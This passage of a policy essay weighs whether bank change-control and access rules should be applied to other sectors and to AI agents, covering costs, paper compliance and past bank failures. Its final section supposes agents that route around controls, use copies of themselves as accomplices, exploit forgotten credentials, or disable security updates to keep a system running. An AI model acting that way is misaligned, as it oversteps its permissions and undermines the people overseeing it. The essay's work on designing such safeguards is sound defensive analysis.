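An outsider can also check these rules without understanding the AI model. An auditor can ask for the list of agents, try an expired token, or compare a release with its approvals. A promise that an agent will behave responsibly is much harder to audit. The rules mostly refer to accounts and changes, so a new model does not make them obsolete. The slow revision of the electricity standards suggests that more specific rules might become outdated.

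### Cost, paperwork and failures under supervision

Small firms would pay more for each change. If a qualified second engineer costs $150,000 a year, that is $30 a change at a company that releases 5,000 changes a year and $3,000 at one that releases 50. A clinic with a single technician cannot segregate duties without hiring someone or bringing in a contractor. The health department estimated that its proposed revision of the Security Rule would cost about $9 billion in the first year, and hospital groups asked it to withdraw the proposal, partly because of the cost.

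Suppliers could reduce this burden. A company that runs record systems for 200 clinics can employ one team of reviewers for all of them, so each clinic only needs to approve the timing. However, the clinics would depend heavily on the supplier, and one mistake by the supplier could affect all 200 at once. Regulators can also exempt small firms from some duties, as New York does, while keeping the limits on access, which cost less than a second engineer.

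Even audited organizations can comply on paper without being secure. RTO Insider's *CIP* (2026) reports that speakers at a workshop held by the Texas regional body warned utilities that meeting the CIP standards is not enough to make them secure. It also reports that NERC received only one report of a qualifying cyber incident in 2025, which could mean either that utilities were secure or that few incidents met the definition. A sector that copies the bank rules should therefore test its controls, for example by attempting a forbidden release, as well as collect documents about them.

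Knight Capital, TSB and Capital One all failed despite heavy supervision, which weakens any claim that supervision is sufficient. Each firm had left out or misapplied a control, so these failures do not show that the controls themselves are useless. They suggest that other sectors would benefit less than banks have if they copied the rules without the examiners, and even with examiners the rules have not always been enough at banks.

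### Rules for people, applied to capable software

The most serious objection is that banks designed these controls to stop mistakes and fraud by people. A dishonest employee usually wants money, fears prison and needs an accomplice if the bank divides duties. An AI agent doesn't fear prison, can try thousands of ways to reach its goal and may be able to use copies of itself as accomplices. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge part of this problem when they write that governance designed for people does "not always translate effectively" to agents.

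The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, says in *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) that traditional access management is built around long-lived accounts that belong to people. Just-in-time access largely solves that problem. But a reader commented on NIST's blog post that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there, and just-in-time access does not solve this. In an example from the joint guidance, a company tells an agent to keep a system running as much as possible, and the agent, perhaps using only legitimate permissions, switches off security updates to avoid restarts.

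NIST acknowledges in the same post that even an agent with strict limits may exploit a flaw or find a forgotten credential. The bank rules would therefore not fully protect other sectors against a capable agent. Those sectors would also need isolated test environments, limits on communication between agents and a practised way to shut agents down, as NIST, NSA and CISA recommend to AI developers. A sector that copied the bank rules unchanged would also have their five gaps, including logs that record the wrong actor and reviewers that share the author's blind spots.

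This objection is a stronger argument against relying on the rules alone than against adopting them. An agent that looks for a way around an obstacle does less harm if it holds fewer credentials and cannot approve its own release. Access limits are the easiest part to transfer, because they can take effect without an examiner and even a small firm can apply them. An independent human approver is worth the extra cost where one faulty change could stop payments, cut power or injure a patient.
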